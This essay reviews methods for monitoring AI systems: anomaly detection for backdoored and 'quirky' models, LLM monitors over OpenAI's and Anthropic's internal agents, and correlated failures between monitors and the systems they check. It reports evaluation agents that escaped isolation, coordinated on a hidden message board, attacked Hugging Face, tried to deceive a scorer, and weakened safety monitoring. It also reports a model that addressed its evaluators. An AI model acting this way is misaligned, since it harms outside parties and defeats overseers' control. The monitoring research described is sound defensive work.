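In 2024, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that used only activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) then made the test harder. With only two names, a monitor could succeed just by detecting that the name was not Alice, so the paper used 16 names for each role, with four of the Alice-like names in the trusted data and the other twelve in the test. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse on many of the tasks after this change, so it had probably been detecting the name.

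The team's mechanistic monitors relied on attribution. For each part of the network, they estimated how far the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if that part's activations took their average values. The resulting list of effects shows which parts the answer depends on. The monitor then measures how unusual the list is, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case is more isolated than its neighbours. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks:

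| What the monitor examines | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution was slightly better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. It did much better on one Mistral task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 0.957 and activations scored 0.513, both using the local outlier factor. A simple combination of the two brought no overall improvement.

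Results also varied widely between tasks. The average monitor scored about 0.9 on addition with either model, but did no better than chance on sentiment, where the model judges whether a text is positive or negative. EleutherAI found that success depended largely on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were, and that these activations were closer together in Llama.

Two results are relevant to the monitors for satellites. A monitor somewhat like Mousist's, which reworded the question and measured how much the answer changed, scored 0.506 on Mistral, presumably because Bob's rule gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. The activation monitors worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would not. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when the answers would match and 0.790 when they would differ. This is encouraging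 because the proposal depends on detecting different mechanisms behind identical outputs, but the monitors may have detected the role in the prompt rather than the rule the model used.

Monitors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test cases as a group. The best of these scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An onboard monitor of this kind would have to collect a batch of cases first, so it could not stop the first fault.

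### Nudging the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares a new case with trusted examples without using the network's activations. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how each one affects the network's loss, a measure of error, on the trusted examples and the new case. The new case needs no label because its loss is measured against the network's original answer. If two cases rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

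Suppose a network recognises a trusted photo of an aeroplane by its wings. Someone has also given the network a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a small checkerboard appears. Four changes to the weights might shift the loss as follows:

| Photo | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | |
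| New aeroplane, recognised by its wings | +4 | −2 | +2 | −4 | 1 |
| Frog with a checkerboard | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The monitor averages these correlations over the trusted examples and raises an alarm if the average is too low. This should work for backdoors because a hidden rule that leaves normal behaviour intact has to depend largely on weights that normal behaviour doesn't need.

The team tested the method on versions of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, that they had trained to give a hostile reply under certain conditions. These are the AUROC scores:

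| Condition for the hostile reply | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Nudging the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed marker, after training to hide from the Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are the best results so far for a mechanistic method, and the advantage is largest where activation monitors perform poorly. However, all three faults were deliberately introduced and had a clear trigger. At recognising images of unfamiliar kinds of objects, the method scored 0.865, while a simple comparison with the nearest known images scored 0.906.

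Keenan and colleagues also achieved a perfect score of 1.0 on a quirky arithmetic model, but under easier conditions than EleutherAI's. They used only the names Alice and Bob, kept the test questions as difficult as those in training, and analysed the test cases as a group. In EleutherAI's harder version, some activation monitors also scored 1.0 on addition.

The method is slow for onboard use. It took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma on a powerful data-centre chip, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods. For an eight-billion-parameter model, it took 26 seconds. The team suggests using it only to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less computation, as a language model does in the cascades that screen for misuse.

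### Good reasons that look suspicious

One objection is that a behaviour can have many legitimate causes, some of them rare. If the lock in the vault example had stopped a thief in only 0.5% of trusted cases, the monitor could leave out the lock and still explain the other 99.5%. It would then raise a false alarm whenever the lock stopped a thief. In ARC's extreme example, there are a billion equally common mechanisms and ε is one in a billion, so the monitor could leave out any one of them.

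Engineers can reduce ε only if the trusted data is clean enough to justify it. They can also have the system choose plans that rely on each mechanism about as often as in the trusted data. ARC expects these false alarms to be manageable.

ARC is more worried about new situations. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, the first time the lock stops a thief, the diamond will be safe for a new reason. ARC accepts that the monitor could flag this just as it would flag tampering. Qantas flight 72 shows why this trade-off is difficult. The false command depended on a sensor reading that had skipped the usual checks after a hold, so a monitor that checks how outputs are produced might have raised an alarm even though both channels agreed. But it would probably have raised the same alarm whenever a hold ended with a correct reading.

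If people are available, they can examine the flagged cases. A system on its own could be restricted to familiar mechanisms, which ARC thinks would still allow it to do a lot, but it would have to give up some good solutions.

ARC's more ambitious answer adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether the lock stops a thief or nobody tries to steal the diamond, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is still there. A thief who takes it has to fake each sensor's reading. The monitor would therefore check only whether the diamond is still the reason the two sensors agree, regardless of how it was kept safe. ARC considers this plausible but has postponed it until there is a working definition of an explanation.

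### Faults in the trusted data

A fault in the trusted data can come to count as normal, like the crooked compass in the drone's recorded flights. Suppose tampering accounts for 2% of the trusted cases and ε is still 1%. Without tampering, the monitor can explain only 98% of the cases, so it has to keep tampering in every set and will never raise an alarm about it. Raising ε to 3% would fix this, but good mechanisms that account for less than 3% of cases would then cause false alarms. To choose ε, engineers would also need to know roughly how common a fault is before finding it.

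Keenan and colleagues measured the effect on an image classifier with a backdoor by adding images with the trigger to the trusted set. The table shows the AUROC for two ways of combining the correlations, a simple average and a version that uses the best-matching class of image:

| Share of trusted images with the trigger | Simple average | Best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 |
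| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The method can therefore tolerate a few bad examples in the trusted data, but it cannot detect a fault that affects all of that data, because a new case with the same fault would match the trusted examples.

Checking that the trusted outputs are correct does not solve this, because the method also requires people to trust the mechanisms that produced them. Bob's correct answers, for example, would pass any such check and bring Bob's rule into the trusted data.

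## AI monitors over the agents of OpenAI and Anthropic

ARC's method needs an explanation of how a network produces its outputs, and nobody has one for a large model. AI companies use a more direct check on the agents they run internally. A second language model reads the records of what an agent did and decides whether any of it looks wrong. Such monitors are now the main oversight of these agents, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a post from the evaluation company Apollo Research.

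The controller here is the agent, a language model that pursues a task by running commands, editing files and using other software. The reference consists largely of instructions in ordinary language. For example, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that, in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor looked for behaviour that did not fit the user's intent or that broke the company's security and compliance rules. No formula turns such a mismatch into a residual, so the monitor has to judge how serious it is. This lets it flag actions that no written rule covers, but its judgement can be wrong.

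### From transcript to alert

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the basic procedure, in which the monitor reads a transcript of the agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do.

OpenAI's monitor in March 2026 was built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's own models. It reviewed the agent's tool use and written reasoning only after a session ended. This delay is acceptable for sessions of a few minutes, but if a session lasts several days, the alarm can come days after the fault.

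OpenAI has since expanded the system. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August 2026, describes monitors that examine reasoning, individual tool actions and sequences of activity. Sequences matter because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful together. An agent that opens a confidential file and then uploads a file to a website may be leaking data, even though either action alone could be part of its job. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass security.

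OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible rule for unexplained deviations, because staff don't have to work out what is wrong before they stop the agent. But the first 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the activity, which may be some time after the agent misbehaved.

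By late October, OpenAI had two more layers between the monitoring model and the people on call: an investigating agent and an automated investigation. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically.

Some checks run before the agent acts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional "auto-review" mode in which another model examines any command that needs elevated permissions. If the command is risky, the reviewing model blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. This leaves no delay between fault and alarm, but the mode doesn't review commands that run without elevated permissions.

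### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Many found ways to communicate and get online, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

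Two employees of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour, relying heavily on AI to read the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

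Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) before the incident, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

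OpenAI had several warnings. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a detail from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the alert in June:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn what this meant |
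| 27 June | A security tool flagged activity that staff traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down a shared server | Rebuilt the server, which wiped the board, and resumed evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nothing |
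| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unknown attacker | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluation, and linked it to the break-in a day later |

An ordinary cybersecurity tool raised the alert that ended the incident, eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on the same day.

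The language-model monitors raised no alarm because they were not running on these cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had put them on many of its large training runs and on most of its internal coding work. It ran the evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

A monitor like the one in March, which waited for sessions to end, might still have been too slow. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, after the break-in had begun, so their transcripts would have reached the monitor too late.

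### "More than a day before"

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some evidence supports this. When the company ran its monitors on the records of the incident, they were very effective at flagging the activity. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. The message board was also almost three days old when the breach happened, so the monitors would have had plenty of material to check.

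These replays show that the records contained enough information for an alarm. A replay can't show whether an alarm would have come in July or whether anyone would have acted on it.

The monitoring described in the statement dates from late August. While reviewing old records, OpenAI used "the hindsight of our investigation" to improve its monitors' recall (the share of relevant cases they catch) for the types of behaviour in the incident. If the deployed monitors include that improvement, OpenAI has checked them against the same case it had adjusted them to catch. They could perform much worse on a different kind of misbehaviour. Similarly, the engineers who repaired the Airbus A330's software could show that it handled two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, but only after they had learned of that pattern from flight 72.

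The statement also includes no false alarm rate, which matters a great deal in an evaluation where hacking is the assignment. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly pages staff about 0.5% of them. Staff would get 100 false alarms, which would take 50 hours to rule out at half an hour each. After dismissing dozens of these, they might well dismiss the alarm about the message board too.

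In June, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert, traced it to agents using a message board and decided that the evaluation could go on. The detection had worked, but it was useless because the staff let the activity continue. After the incident, OpenAI wrote a rule that would have required them to show that the alarm was false or pause the activity.

METR's investigation did not independently confirm the claim either. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its statements was outside their scope. They found some of the agents' records unreliable, though according to OpenAI, none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read.

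A real test would finalize the monitor and its thresholds in advance, then run the monitor on a mix of normal work and incidents its developers had not studied. It would also have to include the people who respond to its alerts.

### How much the monitors see

Monitoring coverage is the share of the controller's activity that reaches the monitor. It was zero for the evaluations behind the break-in. To estimate it for OpenAI's other work, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks at the company from 21 July, with access to its code, the monitors' instructions and about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise, which covered the system as it was up to the day the two arrived.

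*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of how much internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. The share was 99.2% for Codex and roughly 75% to 94% for agents that used OpenAI's models through the Responses API, a general interface for other programs. The second estimate covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and it could be too high or too low.

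If misbehaviour were spread evenly over the traffic, the effect of these gaps would be easy to calculate:

share caught = coverage × share caught of what the monitor reads.

A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reads would catch 89% of all misbehaviour if it read 99.2% of the traffic, 85% if it read 94%, and 68% if it read 75%. By this calculation, extending a monitor from three quarters of the traffic to all of it would increase the share caught more than improving its catch rate from 90% to 95%.

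But misbehaviour isn't spread evenly. The Hugging Face incident came from experimental models with reduced safeguards, working for a long time on tasks that were often impossible. A company could monitor nearly all of its everyday coding and still miss every step of such an incident, much as Livingstone checked Deep Space One's hardware but not the software that froze. An average weighted by traffic hides such gaps, so coverage figures are more useful when broken down by type of work, with the riskiest types listed separately.

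OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. For models in the more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR did not establish how much the expanded system actually covers.

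Earlier, in March 2026, Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and describes it as the first assessment of its kind at any leading AI company. Outsiders found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring within weeks, but the two exercises differed too much in scope to compare the companies.

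Even complete monitoring coverage has to be maintained, because OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in two cases agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### What the written reasoning adds

Most current agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before and between actions. This helps a monitor because the same action can be right or wrong depending on why the agent takes it. On ExploitGym, the agent's task is to attack software, so a command that does this is no cause for alarm, but the reasoning can show that the target has changed. In the July incident, one agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" from its original task, and another described the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope".

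An agent's reasoning can also give a warning before it acts. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A monitor that read the first agent's reasoning could have raised an alarm when it hesitated. But OpenAI's present goal is for a person to learn of an alarm within 30 minutes, which would probably have been too late to prevent that step.

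A monitor has to identify what an agent decides to do, not just whether it mentions hacking. Some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would flag these agents along with the attackers.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that a weak monitor became better at catching misbehaviour by a strong agent when it had more computing time. Reading the agent's reasoning increased both the monitor's accuracy and the benefit of the extra time. The paper also describes two ways to make an agent easier to monitor. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which has similar ability but uses more computing power. The developer can also ask the agent follow-up questions and give the monitor the agent's reasoning behind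 its replies.

It is doubtful that these results hold for current models, because they depend on the agent writing down the relevant reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected in May. Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at working without written reasoning also suggests that monitoring is getting harder, because a monitor can check only the agent's actions when the reasoning is missing.

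Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may be writing for the monitor. Apollo Research tested a model called Argon, which misbehaved significantly less than earlier models but mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. When asked whether it was being evaluated, Argon greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo Research less confident in the low rate of misbehaviour, since the model may behave differently when it does not expect readers. Such reasoning may still be true, but a monitor can no longer assume that the model wrote it without a reader in mind.

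Apollo Research also tested a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. Such a test measures how often a model misbehaves, not how often a monitor would catch it. The two are easy to confuse because a model that rarely misbehaves in tests gives a monitor few chances to fail.

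OpenAI's own evidence from July is more encouraging. The models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated scorer, and similar review showed that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training. However, the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Later models may be harder to read if their reasoning is less informative.

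### What evaluators want developers to show

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on the agent and the available records as well as the monitor, because even a better monitor cannot recover reasoning that the agent never wrote or actions that nobody logged. The institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

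Outside evaluators have therefore started to ask developers for specific, checkable claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a company and try to verify or refute its safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four general claims, one of which is that the company would detect reasoning about subverting its controls. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn set out six claims about monitoring alone, which together are meant to establish whether the company would notice an agent subverting a monitor and would disclose the incident properly.

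The first claim, coverage, is that monitors are in place across all internal deployment contexts. Its scope depends on what counts as deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and Apollo Research elsewhere lists evaluations separately from internal deployment. A developer that applied the claim only to everyday work could satisfy it without monitoring such an evaluation. OpenAI's new requirement is better in this respect because it explicitly includes training and evaluations.

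The second claim, about capability, is that the monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", in which agents operate within the company but outside its control. OpenAI's statement about July is a claim of this kind about one past incident. To support the general claim, a developer would need results on many kinds of incident, including ones it did not anticipate when it built the monitor.

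A monitor could satisfy both claims and the company could still fail to respond, as OpenAI failed to do in June. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine coverage, detection, and whether staff escalate and review alarms properly. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months, because the models and monitors change quickly. For example, OpenAI was already expanding the system while METR was estimating its coverage.

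In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis.

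Apollo Research's third claim, that the monitors themselves are trusted, is harder to check than coverage, which an evaluator can estimate from code and logs. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models. OpenAI's monitor in March, for example, was a GPT model that read the work of the company's coding agents. A model that has learned to accept a shortcut may also approve it when another agent takes it.

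## When the monitor makes the same mistakes as the controller

Engineers worried about monitors that share the controller's errors long before language models existed, because some safety-critical systems relied on two programs that checked each other. In the 1980s, for example, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs' results differed. This method works unless both programs make the same mistake at the same moment.

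Many engineers assumed that programs written by different people would almost never make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported the first rigorous test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it among themselves. Each program took simulated radar echoes, checked whether 15 conditions held, such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

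Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Each program produced 241 outputs per input, and a single wrong output counted as a failure.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But they often failed together:

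| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, a tenth as many. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance.

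These figures somewhat overstate the problem for a monitor that compares outputs. If two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong outputs, the comparison still raises an alarm. However, the final output was a yes-or-no decision on whether to launch, so any two programs that both got it wrong gave the same answer.

### Why the failures coincided

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision that the programs used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed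 every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, so different people made mistakes in the same places. Attending the same university does not explain the common faults, since they appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because earlier researchers had already used it and exposed its ambiguities.

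Two programs that share no fault can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on one in 10,000, 100 times as often, because a failure of one program means the input was hard.

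### The dispute

The experiment cast doubt on N-version programming, in which several separately written programs run side by side and the majority decides. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three former students argued that the programs in the experiment were small, casually written and poorly tested. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

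Nearly five years after first publishing their results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's. The team that analysed it, which included one of the critics, had also rejected independence.

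The NASA result is a strong answer to the complaint about method. It doesn't show that extra versions are useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that they were. In their experiment, the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 for a single program to 4 in 100,000 for a majority vote among three, a 17-fold improvement. Anyone who had assumed that the programs failed independently and multiplied their failure rates would have expected about one in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

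### The cost of shared errors

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that approves or rejects a controller's decisions. Suppose the controller makes an error in a fraction p of its decisions, and the monitor shares a fraction s of those errors, which it always lets through. Of the other errors, it misses a fraction m. The fraction of decisions that are wrong and get through is then

p × [s + (1 − s) × m].

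If the controller errs once in 1,000 decisions and the monitor misses 1% of the errors that it does not share, the results are as follows:

| Share of the controller's errors that the monitor also makes | Errors that get through, per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 60% | 60 |

If a controller makes one error in every 1,000 decisions and an independent monitor misses 1% of those errors, one error gets through in every 100,000 decisions. If the monitor makes the same mistake as the controller in 60% of those cases, about 6 errors get through in every 10,000 decisions, some 60 times as many. Even a 1% overlap lets through about twice as many errors as an independent monitor would.

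Making the monitor better at catching the errors it does not share with the controller barely helps. If it caught all of them, 60 errors per 100,000 decisions would still get through. But the controller alone would make 100, so even this monitor removes 40% of them.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Engineers could try to measure how much two channels have in common, but this takes a great many tests when failures are rare. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a way to avoid this difficulty when one channel is very simple.

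The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. It was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup does much less, uses no software, and is simple enough that its design might have no faults that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "perfect".

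Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If A works or B is perfect, the system works. It can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. The probability that the system fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is p_A × p_B.

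Multiplying the probabilities in the last step requires A's failure on this demand to be independent of B's imperfection. Whether B contains a fault is a property of its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. So once the two probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time.

This reasoning doesn't work for two channels that both fail occasionally, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is hard and that the other is likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is then the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the two channels tend to fail on the same demands. In the example with 1% hard inputs, the covariance is 99 times as large as the product. Littlewood and Rushby avoid estimating the covariance by using the probability that B is imperfect in place of B's failure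 rate.

The drawback is that p_B is hard to estimate. Testing A on realistic demands can give good evidence for a failure rate as low as about one in 10,000. Assessors can't measure p_B this way, because there is only one B and it is either perfect or not. They have to judge how likely B is to be perfect from its simplicity, its tests and any mathematical proofs. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing this probability.

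The assessors' beliefs about the two channels may also be linked. If they see A fail in a test, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C that some common cause makes both channels useless. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the system fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands.

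C makes up half of that figure. If the assessors could justify one in 10,000 for each channel, the product would drop to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over one in 100,000. The bound therefore depends heavily on C, which comes from judgement. C has to cover cases like Qantas flight 72, where both channels received the same false sensor reading and processed it by the same rule.

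Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a simple monitor that checks a complex aircraft system. They warn against deriving the monitor's rules from that system's detailed requirements. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying to London lost engine power with plenty of fuel on board, because the fuel was in the wrong tanks. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the active one had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit detected the low level and issued a warning, but another computer was designed to discard that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the rule was meant to prevent false alarms.

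The requirements were wrong, so a monitor that checked each computer against them would have found nothing. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check what the whole system needs to be safe, such as a minimum amount of fuel in each tank.

A language model can't be the simple channel in this scheme, because nobody can make a serious case that it never fails. A short program that blocks an agent's access to certain files might qualify, but only for the harm that this rule prevents. Broader judgements about what an agent is doing require a complex monitor, so the reliability estimate must again account for the covariance between the monitor's failures and the controller's.

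### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Rewording a question does not expose an error that a model repeats every time. Using a different model as the monitor, preferably one from another company, may help, but two studies from 2025 suggest that this gives less independence than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

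| Data | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 33% | 60% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. In the smaller group, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

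The 60% in the table covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of a controller's errors that a monitor would also make. Suppose the monitor also gets half of the questions the controller missed wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the controller on 60% of those. It would then repeat 30% of the controller's errors, which would still let through about 30 times as many errors as an independent monitor.

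Kim and colleagues also had some models judge the others, using the judge's own answers in place of the correct ones. Each judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was different. A monitor with these biases that oversees a stronger agent would reject some good decisions and approve the bad ones that it would have made itself.

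Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no questions, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, and each model makes 55% of the other's errors, compared with 10% if they were unrelated. A monitor with a similarity of 0.5 to its controller would therefore be near the bottom row of the table of shared errors.

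Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without showing them the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After they adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

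For example, a large Qwen model approved 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the large Qwen model had given the higher approval rate to the less accurate model.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. Goel and colleagues worry that developers will come to rely on AI monitors because people can no longer find strong models' mistakes, just as the monitors' mistakes become more similar to those of the models they check.

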